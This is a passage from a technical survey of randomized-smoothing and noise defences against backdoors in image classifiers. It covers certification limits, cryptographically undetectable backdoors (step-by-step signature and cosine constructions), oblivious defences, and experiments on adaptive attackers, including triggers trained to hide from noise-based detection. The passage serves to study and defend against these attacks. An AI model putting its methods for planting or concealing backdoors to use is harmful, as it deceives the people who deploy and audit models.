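Adding more votes does not extend the guarantee to a visible patch, and choosing better noise can help only so much. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, proved a limit that applies to any noise added to an input, even if the type of noise varies from one input to the next. When a defender receives a finished model, the attacker may also have controlled all of its training. Adding noise to the input still gives this defender a guarantee, but only against short triggers.

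### The limit from dimension

The length used so far to measure a change to an image is the ℓ2 norm. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the sizes of the changes to all the pixel values, and the ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest single change. All three belong to the ℓp family, in which a larger p gives more weight to the largest changes.

Yang and colleagues proved that if an image has a large number of values, d, a method that uses only the vote shares cannot certify an ℓp change much larger than

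min(1, d^(1/p − 1/2))

The theorem leaves open a constant factor that does not depend on d. It follows from two requirements:

- **Robustness.** If a classifier's winning share is somewhat above one half at one input, the same answer must keep at least half the vote at every input within the certified radius. This has to hold for every possible classifier.
- **Accuracy.** For any two inputs at a distance of 1 or more, there must be some classifier whose vote shares differ noticeably between them. Without this requirement, the defender could add so much noise that every image got the same answer, which would be perfectly robust and useless.

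The clouds of noisy copies around nearby images must overlap heavily, while those around distant images must remain distinguishable. Smoothing must therefore roughly preserve distances when it maps images to clouds. A result from the geometry of normed spaces shows how much any such map must distort distances. For the ℓ∞ norm, the distortion grows at least as fast as √d.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the ℓ∞ limit is 1/√3,072, or about 0.018 (4.6 of the 255 brightness steps), up to the constant. Gaussian noise gives a similar figure. Changing every value by t moves the image a distance of 55t. With σ = 0.5, a vote of 99% to 1% certifies a distance of 1.16, which covers t up to 0.021. For an ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels, the same vote would cover only 0.003 per value. The blended Hello Kitty trigger can change a CIFAR-10 value by up to 0.2, about ten times the limit.

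Yang and colleagues call the accuracy requirement very mild. In the ℓ∞ norm, however, two images are at a distance of 1 if a single pixel value changes from 0 to 1, and a classifier of photographs does not need to tell them apart. The bound weakens if the defender lets noise blur such differences. The theorem therefore does not strictly rule out larger certificates for photographs, although the noise must still leave the classes distinguishable.

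For the ℓ2 norm the exponent is zero, so the limit does not shrink as images get larger. Gaussian noise has the same spread in the direction of the attack however many other directions there are. But the limit is a constant multiple of the distance at which images must remain distinguishable, and a patch concentrates a large change in a few values. The white 3 × 3 patch from the previous section has an ℓ2 length of 5.2. To certify a prediction against it with noise on the test image alone and a vote of 99% to 1%, σ would have to be 2.2, more than twice the full range of a pixel value. Enlarging the picture doesn't help, because although the classifier can average more pixels and tolerate more noise, the patch also covers more pixels and its length grows in proportion.

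The limit for the ℓ1 norm is also constant, and Yang and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. With their best noise and a training method that rewards consistent answers, they reached a certified accuracy of 48% on ImageNet and 47% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 radius of 2, although an ImageNet picture has about 50 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 one.

### Using more than the vote count

The theorem applies only to methods that use only the vote shares. Such a method must allow for the worst-case classifier, but no real classifier can have a flat boundary facing every possible attack at once. A defender who also measured how the vote changes in different directions could rule out many of the worst cases and might prove a larger radius for the same vote.

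Yang and colleagues mention an earlier method that computes many more statistics of the classifier's behaviour under noise, but takes about 100 times as much computation. Another method uses the known structure of decision trees. They also suggest looking for schemes that exploit having many classes, since their theorem assumes two. Current certificates compare only the top two answers, so the limit applies to them too. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) still describes the standard bounds as depending only on the vote share and the radius, whatever the model's architecture.

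For backdoors, the most useful extra information would be about training. *RAB*'s bound covers the worst-case learner, which combines faint traces of the trigger. A proof that a particular learner cannot do this could justify a larger certificate, but only for a defender who controls the training run.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that it can be impossible to test a finished model for a backdoor before using it. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key, which it can use to get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the loan amount.

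Their first construction works with any classifier and uses digital signatures, which are easy to check but practically impossible to forge without a secret key. The attacker adds a component that reads part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the component sets the model's answer. A defender who can only query the model will almost certainly never find a valid signature, so the backdoored model appears identical to the original. Even someone who has seen many triggered inputs cannot make a new one without the key.

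A defender who can read the model's code might notice the signature checker. The second construction remains hidden even from a defender who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that feeds an input through many random cosine waves and learns how much weight to give each one:

1. In honest training, each feature has a vector g of random numbers from a standard bell curve and a random offset b. Its value for an input x is cos(2π(g·x + b)).
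2. The attacker chooses a secret vector k and draws each g so that g·k is very close to a half-integer, such as 0.5 or 3.5. In other respects g looks like ordinary Gaussian noise.
3. To activate the backdoor, the attacker adds k to the input. This shifts every cosine by half a turn, plus some whole turns, so every feature changes sign. The weighted sum changes sign too, and the answer flips.

The attacker needs to tamper only with the random numbers and can leave the training data and code unchanged. Finding the backdoor would require distinguishing the altered random vectors from Gaussian ones, which is as hard as certain lattice problems that cryptographers assume no efficient algorithm can solve.

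The trigger changes d^(1/c) of the d input values and has length 2d^(1/(2c)), where c is any whole number the attacker chooses. For 3,072 input values and c = 2, the trigger changes about 55 values and has a length of about 15. The proof describes what happens as d grows, so it does not guarantee that the backdoor is hard to find at this size.

Fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can convert any neural network into one of similar size that behaves identically but that gradient descent leaves unchanged. The conversion makes the network insensitive to a change in any single weight, so the gradient is zero. This result covers ordinary gradient descent but not random noise added to all the weights at once.

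### Smoothing a model without trusting it

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that a defender can limit the effect of a short trigger without finding it. Suppose a model h returns a number between −1 and 1. The defender replaces h(x) with its average over many copies of x with Gaussian noise, written h̃(x). The theorem has two parts:

- For any inputs x and y, h̃(x) and h̃(y) differ by at most (e√2/σ)‖x − y‖, or about 3.84 times the distance divided by σ.
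- The average error of h̃ is at most the average error of h plus 2Lσ√d.

The first part requires no trust in the model. It holds however irregular an attacker makes h, as long as the defender keeps its outputs between −1 and 1, for example by clipping them to that range. The averages can differ only because noisy copies of one input are denser in some places than noisy copies of the other, and each output can count for at most 1 in either direction.

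The second part needs assumptions, but only about the true labels and the inputs. It assumes that the true labels of two inputs a distance r apart differ by at most Lr, and that inputs are spread evenly over some region of finite volume. The robustness part holds without these assumptions, so a defender who doubts them can measure the accuracy of h̃ on trusted examples instead.

The number of queries doesn't depend on the size of the input. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 1,500 noisy copies are enough to estimate h̃(x) to within 0.1 with 99.9% probability, and about 152,000 are enough to estimate it to within 0.01 with the same probability.

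For photographs, the accuracy part of the theorem is too weak to be useful at the noise levels considered here. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, no two images are more than √d apart, so the true labels vary by at most L√d. The extra error the theorem allows, 2Lσ√d, is therefore at least 2σ times the range of the labels, and at σ = 0.5 it is at least as large as that range. Cohen and colleagues' experiments suggest that real classifiers may lose much less accuracy, but the theorem does not prove this.

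The robustness part also has little force against long triggers. Its limit on the change in output reaches 2, the full range, when the trigger is only about half as long as σ. An exact calculation of the overlap between the two clouds gives a better limit, 2(2Φ(‖δ‖/(2σ)) − 1):

| Length of trigger | Largest possible change in output, out of 2 |
|---|---|
| σ/2 | 0.39 |
| σ | 0.77 |
| 2σ | 1.37 |
| 4σ | 1.91 |

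When the trigger is much longer than σ, the clouds hardly overlap, and the attacker can choose the model's outputs on each almost independently. An adaptive attacker who knows σ will therefore use a longer trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues explain that the signature backdoor can also use an error-correcting code, which stores the signature with enough redundancy to survive noise much smaller than the trigger. The defender can respond with a larger σ, but enough noise also makes the model useless on clean inputs.

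### What a vote does to the cosine backdoor

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues built the cosine backdoor with ordinary scientific Python libraries in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (September 2026). In their main test, with 64 input values, the backdoored model had 68.8% clean accuracy, compared with 68.4% for an honest one. The correct key flipped 87% of the answers, and a random key flipped 49%. After they changed a parameter to bring g·k closer to a half-integer, the correct key flipped 99.9%. None of their statistical tests distinguished backdoored models from honest ones, but the researchers note that models this small may not be cryptographically secure.

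Collins and colleagues did not test the smoothing defence or further training, but part of the result for smoothing follows from the construction. The key flips the answer for nearly every input, including noisy ones. If the model approves an application with one noise pattern, it rejects the same noisy application once the key is added. A vote of 70% to 30% therefore becomes 30% to 70% when the attacker adds the key, whatever the noise level.

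This is consistent with the certificate. Cohen and colleagues' bound allows such a complete reversal only if the winning share is at most Φ(‖k‖/(2σ)), where ‖k‖ is the length of the key. This limit is 69% when σ equals that length. The certified radius is therefore at most half the length of the key, so a correct certificate never covers this trigger.

Adding more noise weakens the majorities without removing the backdoor. Honestly trained models of this type must have similarly weak majorities on typical inputs, because otherwise the defender could detect the backdoor by measuring how strong the majorities are. The noise needed to hide the trigger would therefore damage an honest model's vote just as much.

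Smoothing does not address every undetectable backdoor, even in principle. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) constructs backdoored models whose distribution is almost identical to that of honest models, so even an observer with unlimited computing power could not reliably tell them apart. Someone with the secret key can find very different inputs that the model maps to unusually similar outputs. Smoothing limits how much the outputs of nearby inputs can differ, but it does not keep the outputs of distant inputs apart.

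### Querying far from the input

Smoothing also fails if the attacker corrupts the model's answers for one particular input and everything near it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, give the example of a tax authority that buys a fraud detector containing a secret list of people to favour or harass. If the model gives the wrong answer for one person's tax return and all similar ones, every noisy copy of that return gets the same wrong answer. When each input consists of many values, even a wide neighbourhood is a negligible share of all possible inputs, so the model's average accuracy hardly changes.

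Their alternative is to query the model at random points far from the input and calculate the answer from the results. This relies on random self-reducibility, which means that for some problems, the answer for any input can be calculated from the answers for random inputs. Computer scientists have used this property since the 1980s to correct programs that occasionally give wrong results.

Suppose the true score is 3x + 2 for x between 0 and 1. The model is correct except between 0.49 and 0.51, where the attacker has set the score to 10. The defender wants the true score at 0.5, which is 3.5. Averaging over noise with σ = 0.002 gives 10, because the sampled points, such as 0.498 and 0.503, lie in the altered interval. A defender who instead queries two random points, say 0.7 and 0.9, gets 4.1 and 4.7. The straight line through these values gives 3.5 at 0.5.

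Each random point has only a 2% chance of falling in the corrupted interval, so at least 96% of such pairs give the correct score. The defender repeats the process with new pairs and takes the median. Corrupting a different input would not help the attacker, because the queries are spread over all inputs whichever input the defender asks about.

With n input values, the method for an input x* works like this:

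1. Draw a point x at random from the whole region of possible inputs.
2. Draw a second point x′ on the line that runs from x* through x to the edge of the region. Choose its distance from x* so that x′, taken by itself, is also evenly distributed over the region.
3. Query the model at x and x′, and extend the straight line through the two answers back to x*.
4. Repeat with new points and take the median.

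In the second step, if the defender picked x′ uniformly along the line, it would fall close to x* far too often, where the attacker may have corrupted the answers. Almost all the volume of a high-dimensional region lies far from any given point, so the correct probability density for the distance r from x* is proportional to r^(n−1), which usually places x′ near the far end of the line.

A simpler method would be to query a random point u and the point x* − u, then add the answers. For a linear function without a constant term, the sum equals the answer at x*. The method works in modular arithmetic, where x* − u is as random as u. But with ordinary numbers, the distribution of x* − u depends on x*, which the attacker may have chosen, and x* − u may lie outside the region of valid inputs.

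The number of queries does not depend on n, and the basic method needs no labelled examples, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes a number of examples proportional to n. But both random points usually lie far from x* and at similar distances, so a small error in either answer can tilt the line enough to cause a large error at x*. To guarantee an error of at most δ, the theorem requires the model to be within δ/(20n) of the truth on at least 99% of inputs. With n = 3,072 and δ = 0.1, the allowed model error is less than two millionths.

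*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* also gives an improved method that compares the model with some correctly labelled examples to remove systematic bias. Errors then grow roughly as n^0.9 instead of n, provided the noise in the true labels is harmless.

### The structure this defence needs

This kind of defence assumes nothing about how the attacker built the model, but it needs the model to be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a modest number of examples. The theorems also assume that inputs are evenly distributed over a known region and that the true labels nearly follow a rule connecting the answer at x* with answers at other inputs.

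The rule can also be a polynomial of degree m, in which case the defender queries m + 1 points on a line and fits a curve through them. Errors can grow by a factor of around (nm²)^m, where n is the number of input values. For a quadratic function of 3,072 values, that is about 150 million, ignoring constants.

Another method in the paper applies to some functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees. Any such function is a weighted sum of simple patterns, each depending only on whether the number of "yes" answers in some group of inputs is odd or even. If all the patterns that matter have large weights, a known algorithm can find them by querying the suspect model. The attacker cannot add or hide a pattern with a large weight without making the model noticeably less accurate. The defender then estimates the weights from trusted examples, which produces a clean model that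 barely depends on the attacker's choices.

Without such a rule, when each input has an unrelated random label, the model's answers for other inputs give no information about the label of x*. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* proves that in this case a defender who queries the model gains essentially nothing over one who learns from new examples. The proof covers defenders who cannot see inside the model. For defenders who can, the paper cites a similar result by Paul Christiano and others, based on cryptographic assumptions.

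Nobody has found a rule of this kind for photographs, although they have plenty of structure. A point on the straight line between a photograph of a frog and a random image is usually not a recognisable picture, and its label does not determine the frog's label. Realistic photographs are also far from evenly distributed over all possible pixel values. The paper calls its results preliminary and leaves open whether other common kinds of data have suitable rules, and whether access to the model's weights would let the defence apply more widely.

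## Experiments on image classifiers, with fixed and with adaptive attackers

No certificate covers a visible patch on photographs, so only experiments can show whether noise works there. In these experiments, training with noise stops attacks that rely on finely tuned changes to the poisoned images. Adding noise to test images does almost nothing against a plain patch, and an attacker who expects noise can choose a trigger that survives it.

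### Plain noise against finely tuned poisons

Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, tested plain random noise separately from other defences. The attack, Gradient Matching, has no trigger and targets one chosen test image. It alters 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, changing each pixel value by at most 16 of the 255 brightness steps, the same limits as in *DP-InstaHide*'s main experiment. The researchers made 20 poisoned datasets and trained a ResNet-18 on each, with and without new noise in every pass.

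| Defence | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 93.5% |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 32 steps | 0% | 89.5% |
| Plus or minus 32 steps at random | 5% | 89.3% |
| Uniform noise between −32 and +32 steps | 0% | 91.6% |
| "Friendly" noise, up to 32 steps | 10% | 91.7% |
| Friendly noise and Gaussian noise, 16 steps each | 0% | 91.5% |

All the models, including the undefended one, trained on randomly cropped and flipped images, so those changes can't explain the fall from 75%. Friendly noise is a perturbation optimised once for each image to be as large as possible without changing the model's output much. Liu and colleagues recommend combining it with random noise, but uniform noise alone did just as well in this test. The uniform noise has a standard deviation of only about 18 steps, which probably explains why it reduced accuracy less than the other two kinds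 of random noise. With 20 datasets, the difference between 0% and 5% is one successful attack.

The noise works because small changes to the poisoned images disrupt the attacker's tuning. The attacker tunes each image so that it changes the model during training in much the same way as an update that would make the model misclassify the chosen test image. Liu and colleagues found that the tuned images lie in small regions where the training error is unusually high, and that altering an image slightly changes its effect on the model.

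Noise succeeded against Gradient Matching because the attacker changes each image differently, so the model has no common pattern to pick out of the noise. Changing all 3,072 values by 16 steps gives a length of about 3.5, or 28 times the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise, and an ideal classifier could easily learn a fixed pattern of that length. A red square looks the same in all 500 images, so the success against Gradient Matching is weak evidence that noise would stop a red square.

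Liu and colleagues also tested their defence against a real backdoor attack, Sleeper Agent. The attacker tunes training images, while keeping their correct labels, so that the model will respond to a trigger patch that appears only at test time. Over 24 datasets, friendly noise combined with Gaussian noise reduced attack success from 83% to 23%, and clean accuracy fell from 91.6% to 89.9%. Strong image augmentation left attack success at 70%. Differentially private training reduced it to 13%, but clean accuracy dropped to 70%. These results don't separate the effect of the random Gaussian noise from that of the optimised friendly noise.

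Clean accuracy fell more when the defender retrained only the last layer of an existing network. The combined noise reduced the success of two triggerless attacks designed for this situation from 100% to 35% and 30%, but clean accuracy fell from 92% to 79%. The frozen layers had not learned to handle noise, which probably explains much of the loss. A defender who receives a finished model and adjusts only its last layer could lose a similar amount of accuracy.

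### Cutting and mixing pictures

*Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* tested mixing and cutting images, without pixel noise, as a defence. The attacker put a 4 × 4 patch on CIFAR-10 images from the target class and left their labels unchanged. The evaluators then added the patch to images from another class.

| Training method | Attack success, 10% of class patched | Clean accuracy | Attack success, whole class patched | Clean accuracy |
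|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57% | 94% | 100% | 85% |
| Mixup | 42% | 95% | 100% | 85% |
| CutMix | 23% | 95% | 36% | 94% |

Ten per cent of a class is 500 images, or 1% of the training set. Mixup makes the patch fainter but leaves it in one piece, while CutMix can cut it apart.

CutMix also raised clean accuracy from 85% to 94% when every training image in the class had the patch. Ordinary training had taught the model to recognise that class by the patch, so it misclassified patch-free images of it, and CutMix made the model learn the objects instead.

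Each figure is an average of only four runs. CutMix did even better in a very similar test in *DP-InstaHide*, so the size of its effect is uncertain, but it beat mixup in both papers. Defenders often combine noise with augmentation, and the result may be due more to cutting than to noise.

### Noise on test images

Li and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the inputs of classifiers that already had a backdoor. One was a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 with a black-and-white 3 × 3 square as the trigger. The poisoning rate was 25%, far above the usual 1% to 5%, so this was a hard test for the defence.

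| Standard deviation of noise, in steps | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.1% | 100% |
| 5 | 91.2% | 100% |
| 10 | 79.8% | 100% |
| 15 | 58.1% | 100% |
| 20 | 36.4% | 100% |

The noise made the classifier nearly useless but left the backdoor fully effective. The square, blended in at one fifth of full strength, still succeeded 99.5% of the time at the highest noise level. That trigger has a length of at most about 1, which is still 13 times the standard deviation of the noise. In a clean-label attack, noise raised the success rate from 98.7% to 99.6%, perhaps because it erased the features that competed with the trigger.

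Moving the trigger worked far better. Flipping each test image reduced the square trigger's success rate from 100% to 0.8%, with a clean accuracy of 93.6%. Shrinking the image by four pixels and padding it at random reduced the success rate to 1.5%, with a clean accuracy of 91.4%. In a separate test, shifting a similar square by two or three pixels brought the success rate below 50%. The classifier had learned the square's position as well as its appearance, and pixel noise does not change the position.

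### Longer triggers and repeated ones

An attacker who expects noise can make the trigger longer. In *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, Sun and Kolter (2023) took two backdoored ImageNet classifiers that had not been trained with noise and averaged each one's outputs over noisy copies of each image, with σ = 0.25. The success rate of a nine-pixel pattern with an average length of 3.1 fell only from 99% to 95%, while that of a single-pixel trigger with a length of 1.0 fell from 80% to 59%.

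An attacker can also use a faint trigger in training and a bright one at test time. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, changed the trigger pixels by only 16 steps in the training images, then used the pattern at full brightness on test images. Whenever the faint trigger worked on more than 20% of test images, the bright one worked on nearly all of them.

This experiment did not involve a noise defence, but it gives a reason for caution when interpreting tests of one. In the linear example, the effect of a trigger is the learned weight times the trigger's length at test time, so even if noise reduces attack success to 20%, the model may still have learned enough for a brighter trigger to succeed.

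Repeating the trigger helps the attacker because some copies survive when the defender moves or removes parts of the image, and because more copies make the whole trigger longer. Turner and colleagues found that random crops and flips made a trigger in one corner almost useless. When the pattern was in all four corners, the attack succeeded more often with the same augmentation than without it. They suggest that augmentation makes the images harder to classify, so the model relies more on the trigger.

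Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *PASTA*, studied repeated triggers in vision transformers, which divide an image into square patches and compare the patches with each other. In each poisoned training image, they put a faint trigger in one patch, chosen at random from a set of locations. At test time they stamped up to 20 copies of the trigger on an image. The defender deleted random patches, shuffled the patches, or did both.

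| Copies at test time | Patches deleted | Patches shuffled | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fixed place | 38% | 43% | 34% |
| 10, fixed places | 93% | 92% | 88% |
| 20, random places | 96% | 97% | 93% |

On CIFAR-10, a 5 × 5 Gaussian blur reduced the success rate of one trigger copy in a fixed place from 100% to 28%, but ten fixed copies still succeeded 82% of the time. On a subset of ImageNet, the same blur reduced the success rate of even ten copies to about 4%. Blurring averages neighbouring pixels and adds nothing random, so these figures don't measure resistance to noise. But ten separate copies also multiply the trigger's Euclidean length by √10, or about 3.2, so the formulas for noise predict that repetition will help the attacker there too.

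### A trigger made of contrast

*INK*, by Liu, Yi and colleagues (2023), uses the variance of an image's brightness, a measure of contrast, as the trigger instead of a pattern. In the simplest version, the attacker gives the target label to training images whose variance is above a high threshold, without changing any pixels. To use the backdoor later, the attacker raises an image's contrast until its variance passes that threshold.

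The paper compared this attack with four others, including Sleeper Agent, by adding Gaussian noise to triggered images. WaNet's trigger slightly warps the image, LIRA's is a faint change found by optimisation, and Narcissus is a clean-label attack. GTSRB is a dataset of German traffic sign images.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, without noise | CIFAR-10, with noise | GTSRB, without noise | GTSRB, with noise |
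|---|---|---|---|---|
| *INK*, changed labels | 99.7% | 99.3% | 96.2% | 98.2% |
| *INK*, clean labels | 98.9% | 96.7% | 98.5% | 89.8% |
| Narcissus | 99.0% | 93.8% | 99.1% | 85.8% |
| Sleeper Agent | 78.6% | 52.3% | 90.3% | 79.7% |
| WaNet | 98.6% | 58.9% | 95.9% | 3.0% |
| LIRA | 95.2% | 13.5% | 98.7% | 85.4% |

Independent noise adds its variance to that of the image. Faint noise hardly changes the total, but stronger noise would raise it and move the image towards the trigger. A defender who used a lot of noise could therefore set off this backdoor on ordinary pictures.

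The comparison gives only attack success, not how much the noise lowered clean accuracy. The results for WaNet and LIRA also differ so much between the two datasets that a single dataset is not enough to rank triggers by their resistance.

The contrast trigger can also survive when someone who receives a finished model tries to clean it by distillation, in which a new model learns from the old one's answers on trusted images. On CIFAR-10, distillation reduced the success rates of the other four attacks to below 4%, while both versions of *INK* stayed above 94%. Trusted photographs vary in contrast too, so some already contain the trigger, and the old model gives these the attacker's label. Adding noise to the trusted images would not remove the high-contrast ones.

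### When the trigger is itself noise

Sun and Kolter tried to defeat smoothing with a trigger that looks like noise, a block of 10 × 10 pixels with random Gaussian values. The attack succeeded 100% of the time on an ImageNet classifier. When they added noise with σ = 0.12 and then cleaned the image with a diffusion model, a generative model that is good at removing noise, its success rate fell to zero. Without the cleaning step, the trigger remained highly effective, and accuracy on images without the trigger dropped sharply.

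The denoiser, not the added noise, stopped this trigger. The attacker chose the block at random but used the same block in every image, so the classifier can learn it like any other pattern. The denoiser, however, treated the block as noise to be removed.

In *NoiseAttack*, by Miah, Icer and colleagues (2024), the trigger is fresh Gaussian noise added to the whole image, and the model learns to recognise the strength of the noise rather than a fixed pattern. Noise with a standard deviation of 5 steps can lead to one wrong answer and noise of 10 steps to another. The backdoor works on a single class, such as aeroplanes. The attacker also trains the model on noisy images from the other classes with their correct labels, so that it ignores the noise there.

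On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 gave the attacker's answers for 93% of triggered images, and its accuracy on clean images was also 93%. The attack needs many poisoned examples. With a VGG-16 network and aeroplanes as the victim class, the attack's success rate ranged from 81% to 91% when 10% of the data was poisoned, but only from 35% to 53% when 1% was.

Adding noise to test images is risky against this backdoor, because 5 or 10 steps of noise on a picture of an aeroplane is very close to the trigger. Adding noise in training is more promising, but the noise has to be strong. The attacker's noise makes all three colour values of a pixel lighter or darker together, whereas the defender's noise is independent for each colour, so a classifier can reduce it by averaging the three values.

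Suppose the defender adds Gaussian noise of 32 steps to every value. After averaging, 18.5 steps are left. An attacker's noise of 5 steps raises this to 19.1, and 10 steps raises it to 21.0. With 1,024 pixels, a classifier could measure the strength of pure noise to within about 2%, so it would still detect the stronger trigger easily, but the weaker one would be borderline. A real photograph also has texture, which makes the measurement harder, so these figures favour the attacker.

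### Attackers who train against the defence

If the attacker knows how the defender changes images, the most direct response is to apply the same changes to the poisoned examples. Li and colleagues randomly flipped the poisoned images and shrank them by up to four pixels before training. Attack success with the black-and-white square was then 100%, whether the test images were flipped or shrunk by up to four pixels. Shrinking the test images by more than the attacker had prepared for made the defence work again. The defender therefore benefits from keeping the strength of a transformation secret, or from choosing a strength that the attacker cannot match without weakening the attack.

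An attack trained to withstand some image transformations can still fail under noise. In *INK*'s comparison, LIRA's training included several image transformations, and the attack kept at least 96% success on CIFAR-10 under the four transformations tested. Noise, which its training had not included, reduced its success to 13.5%.

An attacker facing random noise needs a poison that works on average across the possible noise patterns, not with every one, and can estimate that average from a sample. This weakens the argument in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* that an attacker cannot prepare for random noise because there are far too many possible patterns. The paper's own adaptive attack takes the sampling approach, adding random noise while tuning the Sleeper Agent poisons. Against the combined defence, its success rate was 31%, compared with 22% for the ordinary attack, but the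 margins of error were 8 to 9 points, so the adaptation may not have helped at all. An attacker who also simulated the friendly noise did no better.

This is reasonable evidence that noise can withstand an informed attacker when the attack relies on delicate tuning. The tuned changes stayed within the same limit of 16 steps, so the evidence doesn't cover an attacker who switches to a longer trigger.

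Noise on gradients gave weaker protection. *Strong Data Augmentation* tested differentially private training at two noise levels against a triggerless attack. The stronger noise reduced the attack's success rate from 90% to 1%, but an attacker who allowed for the noise succeeded 40% of the time. Clean accuracy was 82%, compared with 92% for ordinary training. With the weaker noise, clean accuracy was 91%, but the adaptive attack succeeded 86% of the time.

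Other attackers may target the certificate. In *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2021) made barely visible changes to correctly labelled training images to shrink the certified radii of a chosen class against evasion attacks. They reduced that class's average radius by more than 30%, even when the victim trained with Gaussian noise or with stronger methods designed for smoothing. The certificates stay valid but only cover smaller perturbations. A defender who sees small radii may blame a difficult dataset rather than an attack.

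### Noise that helps a backdoor

Noise can also help a model learn a trigger. Turner and colleagues added Gaussian noise to poisoned images before stamping the trigger on top. A little noise usually made the attack stronger, because it hid some of the features that identify the object but left the trigger clean. Heavy noise made the attack ineffective, because the trigger then appeared only on training images with no recognisable object, and the model did not learn to rely on it when a clear object was also present.

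A defender's noise covers the trigger as well as the object, so its effect is somewhat different. But the experiment suggests why faint noise might make a bright patch more effective. The noise obscures fine detail in the frog and barely changes the red square, so the square becomes a relatively better clue.

*Authority Backdoor* (2025) uses noise to protect a deliberate backdoor. The owner of a model trains it to work properly only when the input contains a secret trigger, so that a stolen copy is useless. Because a thief could try to compute a substitute for the trigger, the owner trains the model under random noise to make a substitute harder to find. The noise makes the model's answers less sensitive to small changes in the input, which is also how it can protect a clean model from a short trigger.

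### The attacker's dilemma

A trigger that survives noise can be detected from the model's answers on noisy copies of the plain image. Suppose a model gives the attacker's answer on 95% of the noisy copies of a triggered image. If the trigger is short, the noisy copies of the plain image lie in almost the same region, so the model must give the attacker's answer on many of them too. By the bound from Cohen and colleagues' proof, their share is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), where p is the share for the triggered image.

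| Share for the triggered image | Trigger length σ/2 | σ | 1.5σ | 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 23% | 11% | 0.3% |
| 95% | 87% | 74% | 56% | 9% |
| 99% | 97% | 91% | 80% | 25% |

The better a trigger withstands noise, the more often noise alone makes the classifier predict the attacker's target class. A defender can check for this without knowing the trigger by adding noise to clean images from every class and seeing whether the predictions shift towards the same class.

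Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023) built a detector on this principle in *CBD*. It compares the drift in a suspect model with the drift in clean models that the defender trains, since a clean model may also favour one answer when the noise is heavy. The detector is guaranteed to catch triggers that are short enough and resistant enough to noise. The researchers tested it on attacks that used random patterns of length up to 0.75 and succeeded more than 90% of the time.

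| Dataset | Backdoored models detected | Detection guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 100% | 98% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 100% | 84% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98% | 98% |
| TinyImageNet | 72% | 40% |

False alarms were rare. These guarantees apply to models received already trained and don't require the original training data, so they are more useful in practice than a certificate that requires a thousand training runs.

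The simplest way for an attacker to evade the defence is to use a longer trigger. For the white 3 × 3 patch, which has length 5.2, σ would have to be about 3.5 to guarantee that a backdoor that works on 95% of noisy copies with the trigger also affects at least 56% of those without it. Noise that strong would hide almost all of the picture, and a clean model's answers would probably be just as skewed toward one class.

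Long patches may still be detectable, though without a guarantee. Sun and Kolter used a smoothed version of a backdoored classifier to reconstruct its trigger from a single clean image. They searched for the change of length 5 or 10 that pushed the image most strongly towards each class. The change found for the attacker's class also worked on other images, but the changes found for normal classes did not. This identified the attacker's class in all four classifiers they tested, whose triggers had average lengths from 1 to 48. Four classifiers is a small sample, and the method does not work for triggers that warp the image or apply a photo filter.

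An attacker might instead design the backdoor to stop working when noise is added, so that a noise-based search would miss it. Sun and Kolter tested this by training classifiers to give the attacker's answer for a triggered image but the correct answer once noise was added to it.

| Trigger | Training | Success without noise | Success with smoothing, σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine pixels | Ordinary attack | 99% | 95% |
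| Nine pixels | Trained to hide | 93% | 60% |
| One pixel | Ordinary attack | 80% | 59% |
| One pixel | Trained to hide | 46% | 31% |

Trying to hide the single-pixel trigger reduced its success by almost half, and neither trigger was fully hidden. For the nine-pixel model, the reconstruction method still found a change that worked on 89% of images. An attacker with better training methods might do better, but these results are some evidence that the dilemma is real for small patches.

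Other triggers are harder to detect. The backdoor in *NoiseAttack* affects only one class, so even if noise always activated it, predictions would drift for only one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. The contrast trigger in *INK* has no fixed pattern to reconstruct, and Neural Cleanse, a detector that searches for small patterns, gave similar scores to its backdoored models and to clean ones.

It also matters whether the defender trains the model or receives it from someone else. To stop every trigger, the defender has to detect those that survive the noise and block those that don't. Detection works on a received model at σ = 0.5, because the defender only needs to compare its answers with those of clean models. Blocking works only if the model still gives useful answers with that much noise, and Li and colleagues' ordinary classifier lost more than half of its clean accuracy at σ = 0.08.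 An attacker who supplies such a model can choose a trigger that survives the little noise its users can tolerate but fails at the level used for detection. A defender who trains the model with noise from the start can tolerate more of it, which leaves the attacker a smaller gap between the two levels.

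## Experiments on language models

Noise is harder to use as a defence in text than in images. A trigger in a photograph can be much fainter than the object that determines the class, so moderate noise may hide the trigger and leave the object recognisable. In a sentence, the trigger is often a whole word, as large a signal as the words that determine the class.

### What changes with text

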